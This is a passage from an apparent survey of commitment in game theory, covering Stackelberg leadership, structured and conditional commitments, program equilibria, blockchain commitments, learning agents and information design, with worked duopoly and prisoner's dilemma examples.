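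If the intervals overlap, the leader may again produce 0.8. Suppose it can either promise to produce at most 0.8 or promise nothing. If it promises nothing, the players may settle on the Cournot outcome in which the follower produces 5/4 and the leader produces 0. A leader that expects this prefers to promise at most 0.8, and then produces exactly 0.8. If the intervals were separate, the one containing 5/4 would contain only outputs above 0.8, so the players couldn't expect the leader to produce so little after it chose that interval.

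When intervals may overlap, x is plausible if and only if there are two actions, x′ and x″, with x′ no higher than x″, that each pay the leader no more than x and satisfy

φ(x′) ≤ x′ ≤ x″ ≤ φ(x″).

The designer then offers three sets: x alone, everything up to x″, and everything from x′ upwards. The leader wants to go above x″ in the second set and below x′ in the third, but can't. It therefore does at least as well by picking x.

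Such a structure can leave the leader worse off than in every Cournot outcome. In another example from Bizzotto and colleagues, two firms with complementary production choose sites on a line from 0 to 1 and want to be near each other. In the Cournot outcomes, both settle at 0, at the midpoint or at 1, and each gets 0.5. The follower goes twice as far from the midpoint as it expects the leader to be, stopping at the end of the line. Suppose the leader can promise only to stay at or below 3/4, or at or above 1/4. After the first promise, the follower may expect the leader at 3/4 and go to 1. The leader would like to join it there but can get no closer than 3/4. The second promise may leave the leader at 1/4 and the follower at 0. In both cases the leader gets 0.34 instead of 0.5.

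This can't happen in the original duopoly, where the interval containing 5/11 always guarantees the Cournot profit, whether or not the intervals overlap.

### Sets with gaps

A designer can push the duopoly leader below its Cournot profit only by using a set of outputs with a gap. Bizzotto and colleagues let the leader commit either to producing more than 1/8 and at most 1/3, or to producing an amount outside that range.

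If the leader picks the range from 1/8 to 1/3, it produces the maximum, 1/3, and earns 0.081. If it picks the other set, the players may settle on the Cournot outcome, but they may also expect the leader to produce only 1/8. The follower would then produce 0.729, and the leader's best response would be about 0.226, which falls in the gap. Of the outputs still open to the leader, 1/8 earns 0.0245 and anything just above 1/3 earns less than 0.0237, so it would produce 1/8. A leader that fears this picks the first range, produces 1/3 and earns about a third less than at the Cournot outcome.

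The lowest output a designer can bring about this way is 5/18, or about 0.278. In the harshest threat, the follower expects an output of 0 and produces 5/6. Against 5/6, the leader makes a small profit on any output between 0 and 5/18, breaks even at 5/18 and loses money above it. In a set that contains only 0 and everything above 5/18, the leader's best choice is therefore 0, which supports the threat. If the leader's only alternative to that set is an output of at most 5/18, it produces 5/18 and earns 0.064, about half its Cournot profit.

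The leader can't end up with less. Suppose it did, at some output below 5/18, and take another output, z, between that one and 5/18. Some set has to contain z. If the players expected the leader to produce z or more after picking this set, the follower would produce no more than its best reply to z, and the leader could earn at least U(z), which is more than it is getting. They must therefore expect less than z. But that expectation requires a gap in the set that reaches up to at least 5/18. The gap would include z, which is impossible because the set contains z.

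The general theorem covers games with a single Cournot outcome, in which neither player's action is at an end of its range. The players must either both lose or both gain when the other raises their action, and their best responses must both slope up or both slope down. For each possible threat x, let γ(x) be the other action that would give the leader the same payoff as x if the follower still played its reply to x. The leader's lowest plausible payoff is the lowest value of U(γ(x)) among threats for which γ(x) lies between x and the Cournot action. In the duopoly, γ(x) is 5/18 + 7x/18 for such threats, so the lowest value comes from x = 0.

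Every action that gives the leader at least this minimum payoff is also plausible. If the leader prefers another action to a plausible outcome, the designer can add a set containing only that action, and the leader will choose it. The duopoly's plausible outputs therefore run from 0.278 to about 1.60. Once gaps are possible, letting sets overlap makes no more outcomes plausible. If an action appears in several sets, the designer can remove it from all but one without changing what the players expect, because a smaller set gives the leader fewer ways to deviate.

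Whether the leader can fall below the Cournot payoff depends on how strongly the players react to each other. If the follower expects the leader to produce slightly less than 5/11, by an amount δ, it raises its own output by 5δ/6. The leader's best response is then 25δ/36 below 5/11. The leader's profit falls equally on both sides of its best response, so the other output that earns the same profit as the expected one is 2 × 25δ/36 − δ, or 7δ/18, below 5/11. Any higher output, including 5/11, earns less. The set can therefore contain 5/11 without giving the leader a reason to produce it.

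This works because the product of the two slopes, 25/36, is more than 1/2. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient in all the games their theorem covers when payoffs are smooth. If every unit cost the same to produce, both slopes would be 1/2 and their product only 1/4. The gap would then have to include the Cournot output of 1/3, and the leader could secure its Cournot profit by picking whichever set contained that output.

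### Finer commitment and gloomy expectations

Bizzotto and colleagues show that being able to make more precise promises can hurt a leader if it loses its old options. If the designer adds new sets, the leader can still pick the old ones, so its equilibrium payoffs can't all have been higher before. But if the designer replaces a set with smaller ones that cover it, the leader has to commit more narrowly than before and may do worse. The structure that pushes the leader's payoff down to 1/3 is finer in this sense than having no commitment.

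Finer commitment can hurt the leader even when all the sets are separate intervals. In a variant of the two-site example, both firms do slightly better at the midpoint than at the ends. The leader can commit to 0, to 1, or to being somewhere strictly in between. If it commits to being in between, the players can settle only on the midpoint. Now suppose the middle interval shrinks to 0.01 to 0.99, and each site nearer the ends becomes a set by itself. The interval now has a lowest site, and the players may expect the leader to be stuck there while the follower goes to 0. The leader then prefers to commit to 0, and gets less than it would at the midpoint.

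All these bad outcomes depend on what players would expect if the leader chose differently, and some of these expectations look unreasonable. In the duopoly, a leader that could have earned 0.081 by promising to produce between 1/8 and 1/3 would be unlikely to pick the other set to produce 1/8 and earn 0.0245. A follower who sees it pick that set should conclude that it means to produce 5/11. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction.

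Forward induction doesn't remove every equilibrium that gives the leader a lower payoff than the Cournot outcomes. In the original site example, suppose the leader can commit either to choosing a site from 1/9 up to but not including 4/9, or to choosing one outside that range. If it commits to the range, it can only end up at 1/9, with a payoff of 0.44. If it commits to staying outside the range, the players may expect it to choose 4/9, with a payoff of 0.49. The leader then stays outside the range and gets 0.49 instead of 0.5. The follower learns nothing from this choice, because a leader that expected only 0.49 would also have made it.

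A stronger assumption restores the leader's highest Cournot payoff as a minimum. The leader gets at least this payoff if the players settle on its preferred equilibrium after every choice of a set of actions, since some available set always contains its action from that Cournot equilibrium. This is a lot to assume, because the leader can't control what the follower expects.

### Blurring what the follower sees

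Bizzotto and colleagues also consider a leader that moves first and can choose any action, while the follower learns only which set the action belongs to. In the duopoly, for example, firm 2 might learn only whether firm 1 produced at least 3/2. Firm 2 stays out if firm 1 did, and otherwise expects firm 1 to have produced 5/11 and produces 5/11 itself. Firm 1 therefore produces 3/2, as it did when it could commit only to one of the two intervals.

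The match depends on what the follower may believe when the leader does something unexpected. Suppose firm 2 learns only whether firm 1 produced at least 1.6. Producing exactly 1.6 earns firm 1 0.064. If firm 2 assumed that any lower output meant firm 1 had produced nothing, it would respond by producing 5/6. Firm 1 could then earn at most 0.012 by producing less than 1.6, so it would stay at 1.6. But firm 2's assumption is implausible, because a firm facing a rival output of 5/6 would rather produce 0.139 than nothing. Bizzotto and colleagues therefore require the follower to believe that, among the actions consistent with what it learned, the leader took the one that earns it the most against the follower's reply. Here, only the belief that firm 1 produced 5/11 meets this requirement, and firm 1 cuts its output to 5/11.

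With this requirement, each way of dividing the leader's actions into groups leads to the same outcomes whether the groups limit what the leader can promise or what the follower can see. A designer who can't restrict a firm's promises may therefore achieve the same outcomes by choosing how precisely to report the firm's output. The reports are coarse but never wrong, so they don't raise the problem that Bagwell found with noisy observation.

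### The best structure for each party

The equivalence lets Bizzotto and colleagues solve the designer's problem by choosing the best plausible output. The table shows their results applied to the recurring duopoly, and also includes the simple split at 3/2 and the game without commitment. Consumer surplus is what customers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

| Structure | Leader's output | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit | Consumer surplus |
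|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set (Cournot) | 0.455 | 3.09 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.41 |
| Every output separate (Stackelberg): best for the leader and for joint profit | 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Above 0 and up to 5/18, or any other output: best for the follower | 0.278 | 3.12 | 0.064 | 0.217 | 0.39 |
| Below 3/2, or at least 3/2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.13 |
| Above 0 and up to 5/18, at least 1.60, or any other output: best for customers and total welfare | 1.60 | 2.40 | 0.064 | 0 | 1.28 |

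Customers do best when the leader produces as much as possible, even though this drives out the follower, which would do best if the leader produced as little as possible. Total welfare is also highest at the largest output because customers gain more from it than the firms lose. The leader floods the market because no smaller output it could commit to would earn it more profit.

The best structure for the follower and the best structure for customers each include a set that contains both 0 and 5/11. Both structures achieve their results only if the players expect the leader to produce nothing after picking that set. If the players expected the Cournot outcome instead, the leader would pick the set and produce 5/11, and customers would get 0.41 instead of 1.28. A cautious designer would give up little by choosing the split at 3/2, which has only one equilibrium and gives customers 1.13.

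These rankings change with the cost function. Suppose x units cost 3x − rx²/2, where r is 0.8 in the recurring duopoly. The firms' joint profit is highest at the Cournot outcome when r is below about 0.48. It is highest at the Stackelberg outcome when r is between about 0.48 and 1, because having one firm make everything then saves enough on costs to outweigh the lower price. The follower can gain from a set with a gap only when r is between about 0.59 and 1. The largest plausible output is always best for customers.

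### When players restrict themselves

So far, the designer has chosen which commitments the leader can make, and the follower has been unable to commit. A leader that could decline to commit could always secure its lowest Cournot payoff, and one that could commit to any single action could secure its Stackelberg payoff. In *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006), both players simultaneously choose intervals to limit themselves to, and then each picks an action from its own interval.

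They prove that at least one player must make a best reply to the other's action. If limits kept both players from their best replies, one of them could have gained by committing to a single action slightly closer to its best reply, because the other would have stayed at its limit. This makes it easy to check whether restrictions can produce a given outcome. If any pair of restrictions can, so can a pair in which one player commits to a single action and the other rules out everything above, or everything below, its best reply to that action.

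In the duopoly, firm 1 might commit to 0.75 and firm 2 to producing at least 0.208, its best reply. A Stackelberg leader would raise its output to 1 to make its rival cut back, but firm 2 can't go below its minimum. Firm 1 therefore stays at 0.75 and earns 0.256, while firm 2 earns 0.026 instead of nothing. In the same way, free restrictions can support any output of firm 1 between the Cournot level of 5/11 and the Stackelberg level of 1, but none outside that range.

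When firms set prices, such restrictions can help both sides. In the earlier price example, one seller could commit to any price between 0.667 and 0.714 while its rival promised not to charge more than its best reply to that price. Both would earn more than in simultaneous play, but less than the 0.5 each would earn if both charged 1. Bade and colleagues prove that outcomes of this kind are almost always inefficient. They apply the model to tax treaties between countries that compete for mobile capital, where each country's parliament binds it to a range of tax rates. The treaty can raise both countries' rates somewhat, but not to the efficient level. Committing gradually over several rounds doesn't help either.

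Suppose each player's payoff always rises or always falls with the other's action, and so does each player's best response. Restrictions can then make both players better off than in simultaneous play only if having one of them lead would also do so. Bade and colleagues give an example where a best response first rises and then falls. In simultaneous play, player 1 gets 1.33 and player 2 gets −19.5, mostly because player 1's action harms player 2. If player 2 led, it would choose an action high enough to make player 1 do nothing, leaving player 1 with 0. Player 1 can prevent this by committing to an action of at least 8/9. Player 2's best choice is then a low action, 1/9, to which player 1 responds with 8/9. Player 1 gets 1.78 and player 2 gets −17.8, so both do better than in simultaneous play.

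None of this helps the two prisoners, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) also notes. A prisoner who rules out defecting can expect the other to defect, and gets −10. Commitment can help when the prisoner's dilemma is repeated a fixed number of times. Without it, players would defect in every round, but *Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) shows that they can reach an efficient result if they can first rule out some of their strategies for the repeated game.

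In these models an existing Nash equilibrium always survives, since each player can commit to its part in it. Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, find that a tiny cost of committing can overturn this. Take these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 3, 3 | 0, 7 |
| **Player 1: B** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both to play B. If commitment were free, both could commit to B at once, and neither would gain by doing anything else. If commitment has a small cost, a player who expects the other to commit to B would rather save the money and play B without committing. Player 2 can then rule out B before player 1 has committed. Player 1 then plays A, and both get 3, less player 2's small cost. This is the only outcome that remains if players don't randomise over their commitments.

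Dutta and Ishii let the players rule out actions in successive rounds until neither wants to continue. A player can also publicly give up the right to make any more commitments. They prove that when both players rank all outcomes in the same order, the best outcome is the only one left. The same is true of the stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag together or hunt hares separately. Often nobody has to commit to anything, because a player who expected the worse equilibrium could have forced the better one by ruling out the worse action. A player who rules out nothing must therefore expect the better one.

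Players need to be able to give up the right to make further commitments. Otherwise, both might rule out the best action at the start, each afraid that keeping it open would lead to something even worse. Once one player gives up this right, only the other can still commit, and that player will steer both towards the best outcome still available. The theorem also requires that committing costs little compared with the stakes, and that giving up the right to commit costs less than ruling out an action.

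### Commitments that players can revise

Other commitments can be revised. In *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (2008), Caruana and Einav let players change their minds as often as they like before the game ends, but each change reduces their payoff. With two players and two actions each, there is only one subgame perfect equilibrium. The model therefore determines who gains the power to commit, which Stackelberg's model and that of Bizzotto and colleagues assume from the start. The paper applies this to a firm trying to keep a rival out of its market, and finds that players may delay their moves for strategic reasons even though everyone can see everything.

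In *Production targets*, Caruana and Einav (2008) model firms that compete in quantities by announcing targets and then adjusting them, with large changes costing disproportionately more than small ones. Each firm first sets a high target, which discourages its rival because reversing it would be expensive, and then cuts back as production approaches. Because both firms do this, neither becomes the leader, and the market ends up more competitive than if they had chosen their quantities at the same time.

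Caruana and Einav found the same pattern in the monthly targets of the three big American car makers from 1965 to 1995. Targets rose until two or three months before production and then fell to what the firms built. This fits the theory, although planners who regularly overestimated demand could have produced a similar decline.

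## Commitments that depend on other players' commitments

An unconditional promise by one prisoner can't get both to cooperate, because the other still does better by defecting. But a promise to cooperate if the other prisoner makes the same promise, and to defect otherwise, gives the other a reason to make it too.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive. Each can hire a lawyer or act alone. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate if the other side also has a flexible lawyer, and are aggressive otherwise. Every lawyer knows what type the other side has hired. With the prisoners' payoffs, the spouse who chooses the row gets:

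| | Other hires flexible | Other hires tough | Other alone, cooperates | Other alone, defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hire flexible** | 5 | 0 | T | 0 |
| **Hire tough** | 0 | 0 | T | 0 |
| **Alone, cooperate** | −10 | −10 | 5 | −10 |
| **Alone, defect** | 0 | 0 | T | 0 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice, and if both spouses do it, both get 5. The size of T doesn't matter, so Salcedo's limit of T = 10 no longer applies. A spouse who switches to something else immediately loses the other side's cooperation and gets at most 0, and neither spouse can wait until the other has cooperated and then defect.

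### Promises that refer to each other

It is easy to write conditional promises that no outcome satisfies, or that more than one does. Suppose two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. If two prisoners each promise to do whatever the other does, they could both cooperate or both defect. If one promises to match the other and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome fits.

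These promises are circular because each refers to an action that depends on that same promise. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting a promise refer only to the other player's promise. They start with a list of commitment devices for each player and a rule that assigns one pair of actions to every pair of devices. The players choose their devices at the same time, and the rule determines their actions. For example, the shops could each post a price of $500 and promise to sell for $50 less than the other's posted price. Both would then sell at $450.

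In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) still let players make promises about actions, and resolve conflicts between the promises afterwards. If exactly one outcome fits the promises, the players carry it out. If several fit, they carry out the one that everybody likes best, so two prisoners who promise to match each other both cooperate. If there is no such outcome, every player gets their worst payoff in the game. For the prisoners that would mean −10 each, which no pair of actions in the base game produces. Somebody would have to impose this penalty, so the arrangement changes the payoffs as well as the commitments.

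### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues prove that in any finite two-player game, a single set of commitment devices can support every outcome that gives each player at least their min–max payoff. A player's min–max payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can impose on them if they respond as well as possible. Outcomes can include lotteries over combinations of actions. Players who meet only once can therefore reach the same payoffs as in the folk theorems for repeated games.

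The devices must be voluntary. Each player can decline to commit and take any action, and no device can respond to the particular action an uncommitted player chooses. In the divorce, declining to commit means acting alone. No equilibrium can give a player less than the min–max payoff, because an uncommitted player can choose the best reply to whatever the other player's device does against uncommitted opponents.

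The duopoly shows how the proof works. With conditional commitments, the firms can toss a coin for the right to produce 5/6 alone, without needing a mediator:

1. Each firm submits a proposed plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback output.
2. If the plans are the same, the devices add the two numbers and drop the whole part. Firm 1 produces 5/6 if the result is below 1/2, and firm 2 does otherwise.
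3. If the plans differ, or a firm declines to propose one, each firm produces its fallback output.

In equilibrium, both firms propose this plan, pick their numbers at random and set a fallback output of 1. Neither firm can bias the draw, because if firm 1 submits 0.3 and firm 2's number is equally likely to be anything, the result is still equally likely to be anything. A firm that proposes another plan faces a rival output of 1 and can't make a profit. Each firm therefore earns 0.208 on average, which the mediator who controlled information and timing could approach but not reach.

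In other games a player may have to randomise the fallback action, because the opponent could exploit a predictable one. The player then draws the action at random before submitting the device, and the rules don't let the other device respond to the result. The theorem also extends to more than two players if the punishing players can coordinate their actions.

A lottery between two outcomes needs even less. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two parents in a custody dispute each seal a 1 or a 2 in an envelope, with one parent getting custody if the numbers match and the other if they don't. The parents could also submit their choices openly, each as a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Only the parent who submitted a number would know which it was until that parent revealed the factors.

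### Programs that read each other

The theorem treats devices as abstract objects. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) uses computer programs that can read each other's text before choosing an action. Each prisoner submits a program that cooperates if the two programs are identical and defects otherwise. If one prisoner submits this program, the other gets at most 0 by submitting anything else, so it is an equilibrium for both to submit it. Comparing the two texts doesn't require running either program, so this avoids the circle. In *Program equilibrium*, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) trace the idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

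With more players, each program compares every other program with its own text. If all match, each plays its part in the agreed outcome. If one player's program differs, the others hold that player to the min–max payoff. Tennenholtz shows that this supports any outcome that the players can reach by randomising independently and that gives everyone at least the min–max payoff. Independent randomisation prevents the duopoly firms from taking turns by lottery, so the most they can both earn is 0.156, by producing 5/16 each, instead of 0.208.

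The programs must also match character for character. If one prisoner renames a variable, both programs defect, even though they still describe the same policy. Two people who had never spoken would be unlikely to write the same text. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

Van der Hoek and colleagues propose programs that reason about each other instead of comparing text. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, offers another remedy, a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates what its opponent would do against it and does the same. If both prisoners submit such programs, each simulation may set off another, but every step has a chance ε of ending the chain. With ε at 1 percent, the chain lasts 100 steps on average. It always ends with a program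 cooperating, and every earlier program in the chain copies that move.

This flexibility leaves a small opening for cheats. A program that always defects gets T whenever Oesterheld's program cooperates outright. If T is 12 and ε is 1 percent, it gets 0.12 on average, far below the 5 from cooperating. But the remedy fails if T is above 20, because a program that defects occasionally then gains more from defecting than it loses when the other program copies it. Tennenholtz's program has no such limit, because it always defects against a program whose text differs from its own.

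### When players have private information

A player's choice of commitment device can reveal what that player knows. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and two people must both be there to dig it up. One lives at the first place and the other at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. If they can't communicate, they can dig it up at most two thirds of the time.

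Now suppose each person can choose between a stubborn device, which keeps its owner at home, and a flexible one. The flexible device sends its owner to the other person's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if the other device is also flexible. Each person chooses the stubborn device only when the treasure is at their own home. They then always meet where the treasure is.

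In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, Forges (2013) lets players choose conditional commitments after they learn their private information. The possible equilibrium payoffs are the feasible payoffs that meet two conditions. The first is incentive compatibility, which means that no player would gain by pretending to have different information. The second is that each player, whatever their private information, gets at least the payoff to which the others could hold them without knowing that information.

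*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) shows that incentive compatibility is no longer necessary if the devices can also disclose private information that the other players can verify. Each device shows its owner's information only to players who have chosen the expected devices. If everyone has, they all learn one another's information and carry out the agreed outcome. If one player hasn't, the others share their information only among themselves and punish that player. The secrecy can matter because a well-informed player may be harder to punish.

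Their main example concerns two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a territory worth 1, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Suppose fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, country 2 wins with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and country 1 thinks the army is strong with probability 0.4. An offer of 0.5 would always avoid war and leave country 1 with 0.5. Only a weak country 2 would accept 0.2, but offering 0.2 gives country 1 an average of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. Country 1 therefore offers 0.2, and a strong country 2 fights. On average, country 2 gets 0.5 from the war and country 1 gets 0.3, so the war wastes 0.2 in total.

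If a strong country 2 let in inspectors, they would also find a weak point that country 1 could attack, so country 2 would do better to keep them out and fight. With conditional disclosure, country 2 can let them in on the condition that country 1 has bound itself to leave the weak point alone and to offer 0.6 to a strong country and 0.3 to a weak one. When country 2 is strong, each side gets 0.1 more than it would from war. Forges's devices can't support this agreement, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong.

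Conditional disclosure is necessary here only because the inspectors can't check the army without finding the weak point. If they could check the army alone, a strong country would always invite them, and country 1 would know that a country that refused was weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton think advanced AI agents could face the same problem if proving one fact about themselves meant sharing their source code or all the parameters of a neural network. They also extend Oesterheld's program to games with private information, but their version leaves a small chance of disclosing facts to someone who will misuse them.

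### Too many equilibria

A theorem that allows every outcome above the min–max payoffs predicts very little. In the duopoly, those payoffs are 0, so each firm could commit to producing nothing as long as the other did the same. If one firm refused, its rival would produce 1 and the firm would still earn nothing. At the other extreme, one firm could commit to producing 5/3 while its rival produced nothing. The price could therefore be anything from 2.33 to 4.

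The prisoners can disagree about which plan to adopt. When T is 12, they could agree that both will cooperate two thirds of the time, and that otherwise player 1 will defect while player 2 cooperates. Player 1 would get 7.33 on average and player 2 would get 0. Player 2 would prefer that both always cooperate, or that the roles be reversed. All three plans are equilibria, and so is mutual defection. If each prisoner submits a device that accepts only their own favourite plan, both get nothing.

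Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a sale at an estate agent's office. The buyer and the seller can each sign any of many contracts, but the sale takes place only if both sign the same one. They argue that talking beforehand makes this fairly likely, even if nothing said is binding. This is convincing when one contract is clearly best for both sides, but talking may not settle a disagreement over who gets the 7.33. In the preliminary draft *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) proves that a suitable commitment protocol can always achieve an efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody could improve on without hurting somebody else, but efficiency doesn't determine how the gains are divided.

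With four or more players, Bastianello and Ismail's approach makes every combination of actions an equilibrium, including those that everybody dislikes. The players can arrange their promises so that anyone who departs from the plan always causes a conflict, which gives everyone their worst payoff.

### The advantage of committing first

A player who can commit before the others can settle the dispute in their own favour. When T is 12, player 1 could announce: "If you bind yourself to cooperate, I will cooperate slightly more than two thirds of the time. Otherwise I will always defect." Player 2 gets slightly more than 0 by accepting and 0 by refusing, so player 2 accepts and player 1 gets almost 7.33. In the duopoly, firm 1 could promise to produce 5/6 if firm 2 binds itself to produce nothing, and to produce 1 otherwise. Firm 2 can't profit by refusing. Firm 1 earns 0.417, a little more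 than the Stackelberg leader's 0.4, and customers pay 3.17 instead of 3.

Players can make such promises on blockchains, shared digital ledgers that can run programs called smart contracts. Anyone can read a smart contract, and its author generally can't change it after publishing it. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach model this in *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021). Publishing a contract removes some of the author's future options, and which ones it removes may depend on the contracts that others publish later. With one contract, the result is the Stackelberg outcome. With two, the first player can reward or punish the second player's choice of contract, as in the examples above.

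In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2024) call commitments absolute if they are irrevocable and can depend on other commitments. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) applies them to a market with several vendors and one buyer. The first vendor to commit sells at the full price and gets the item's whole value, so the buyer and the other vendors get nothing.

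Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can make such commitments one after another, in any order. A game is resilient if all the players have the same favourite outcome and it is already the equilibrium, because nobody can then gain from a threat. Other cases are harder to recognise, as Landis and Schwartzbach show with two escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's money until a sale is complete.

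In one contract, the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the item, and both sides leave a deposit. The buyer then accepts the delivery or disputes it. In a dispute, the contract checks the item against the fingerprint, and a buyer who disputed a correct delivery loses the deposit. If the item is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 6 and the deposit is 3, the buyer should gain 4. But a seller who commits first can threaten to send the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. The buyer gives in, because losing the deposit still leaves a gain of 1, while refusing leaves 0.

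The seller doesn't receive that deposit, so this attack requires some malice. A deposit above 4 would make the buyer refuse. But in the full version of the contract, the seller can also submit garbage, and Landis and Schwartzbach find that this makes the attack work for any deposit.

The other contract is resilient. When the buyer and seller disagree, both must deposit more money, and an outside judge who is right more than half the time decides who gets it. The judge might side with a buyer who wrongly disputed a delivery, so the seller no longer benefits from forcing a dispute. The threat is also too weak to make the buyer give in.

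A game may be resilient to one commitment but not to two. In one of Landis and Schwartzbach's examples, no player can change the outcome by committing alone. If two of the three players can commit, the first can force the second into an outcome the second likes less. The third player could prevent this by committing before both of them, but not by committing last. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that a game that is resilient when a given number of players can commit is also resilient when fewer can. A designer who finds that a game is resilient when every player can commit therefore doesn't need to check the cases with fewer.

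That check is easy for two players who move in turn and see every move. A program can work backwards from the end of the game, keeping the outcomes that the first player can force by threatening the second with something worse. The time this takes grows only with the square of the size of the game. When a game can have any number of players, both finding the equilibria and testing for resilience are PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows an efficient method for either. With three players who can't see all the moves, even testing resilience to a single commitment is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient method for that either. An ordinary user of a complicated contract is therefore unlikely to know whether somebody could exploit it in this way.

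### Agents that learn to make commitments

Zhu and colleagues use a much simpler promise and let AI agents learn when to make it. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself. The agents see all the proposals, and each decides whether to commit. They must carry out their proposals if they all commit, but they all choose freely if any agent declines. Each agent's promise therefore depends on everyone else's, but no agent has to reveal its code or general strategy. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma under these rules, and the best one for both players. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

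The agents learn by trial and error to increase their own rewards. Each agent also estimates how a change in its proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit, whereas most such methods treat other agents as part of the environment. One version of the training adds a penalty for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be with no agreement. The penalty makes good agreements easier to find, but it also means the agents aren't trained purely to increase their own rewards.

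In a prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and to defect when they had no agreement. They also refused to commit to cooperating with a partner who proposed to defect. Agents that learned independently, without commitments, settled on mutual defection. The method also led to cooperation in a 16-step game played by two agents on a line. Each could gain by moving towards the other's starting point, but the other would lose more than the mover gained.

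A third game shows why the length of a promise can matter. If only one agent gives way, it gets −1 and the other gets 2. If both give way or neither does, both get 0. No agreement about a single step can help both agents. When they could propose several steps at once, they learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per step.

The method also worked in a public goods game with 2, 3, 5 or 10 agents, who agreed to their joint proposals more than 99 percent of the time. These are small groups, and the number of possible joint proposals grows exponentially with the number of agents. The agents can propose only particular actions, so they can't promise a lottery over actions. The software enforces every agreement, so the experiments show that agents can learn which promises to make, but not how they would make those promises binding outside the experiments.

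### Where promised payments belong

One method that Zhu and colleagues used for comparison lets agents agree on payments to each other. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who can commit both to an action and to payments that depend on the outcome. When T is 8, a prisoner acting as leader could commit to cooperating and promise to pay the other prisoner 3 for cooperating too. The other prisoner would then get 8 either way and could cooperate, which would leave the leader with 2.

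When T is 12, the same approach would require a payment of 7 and leave the leader with −2. The leader would do better to commit to defecting and pay the other player 10 for cooperating, which would leave the leader with 2 and the other player with 0.

These promises change the base game, because they add money to some outcomes and take it from others. Like the fine of 4, they belong to mechanism design. A conditional promise to cooperate leaves every payoff as it was and changes only which outcomes the players can bring about. The deposits in the two escrow contracts also change payoffs, so a designer who adjusts them is changing more than the structure of the game.

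## Guarding against unwanted equilibria

Mutual defection remained an equilibrium under most of the arrangements that let two prisoners cooperate, including the hidden order of moves and the conditional promises. A design partially implements an outcome if at least one equilibrium leads to it, and fully, or uniquely, implements it if every equilibrium does. Obedience constraints guarantee only partial implementation, because a player who expects the others to ignore their recommendations may do better by ignoring hers too.

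### A recommendation that both firms may ignore

Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, study games in which each player decides whether to act, and becomes more willing to act as more of the others do. In their main example, two firms decide at the same time whether to invest. Investing costs firm 1 7 and firm 2 8. A firm that invests gets 3 if the other invests too, and 9 if the state is good. Good and bad states are equally likely, and staying out pays 0. Investing therefore pays:

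| | Bad state, alone | Bad state, both invest | Good state, alone | Good state, both invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1** | −7 | −4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Firm 2** | −8 | −5 | 1 | 4 |

A government wants as many firms as possible to invest. If it can count on the firms to follow any recommendation that satisfies the obedience constraints, it should always tell firm 1 to invest, and tell firm 2 to invest whenever the state is good and 80 percent of the time when it is bad. When firm 2 hears "invest", it puts the probability of a good state at 5/9 and breaks even if firm 1 invests. Firm 1 earns 0.2 on average. The government expects 1.9 firms to invest.

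But if firm 1 expects firm 2 to stay out, it loses 2.5 on average by investing. If firm 2 expects firm 1 to stay out, it loses 3 by investing when it hears "invest". Neither firm ever investing is therefore also an equilibrium, and neither firm is close to wanting to invest. The government would have done better to reveal the state. Both firms would then invest in good states and stay out in bad ones, whatever they expected of each other, which would guarantee that one firm invests on average.

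A designer who assumes adversarial selection judges each design by its worst equilibrium. In games like this one, that is the equilibrium in which the fewest players act. The designer can find it by starting with nobody acting and letting a player switch only if she would strictly gain given who has already switched.

### Removing the bad equilibrium with private signals

The government can improve on full disclosure with a public announcement. Firm 1 is willing to invest alone if it thinks the probability of a good state is above 7/9. Suppose the government announces "good" in every good state and in slightly less than 2/7 of bad ones. Firm 1 then invests after "good" whatever it expects firm 2 to do. Firm 2 can work this out, so it invests too. The average number of investing firms is just under 1.29, and there is no bad equilibrium.

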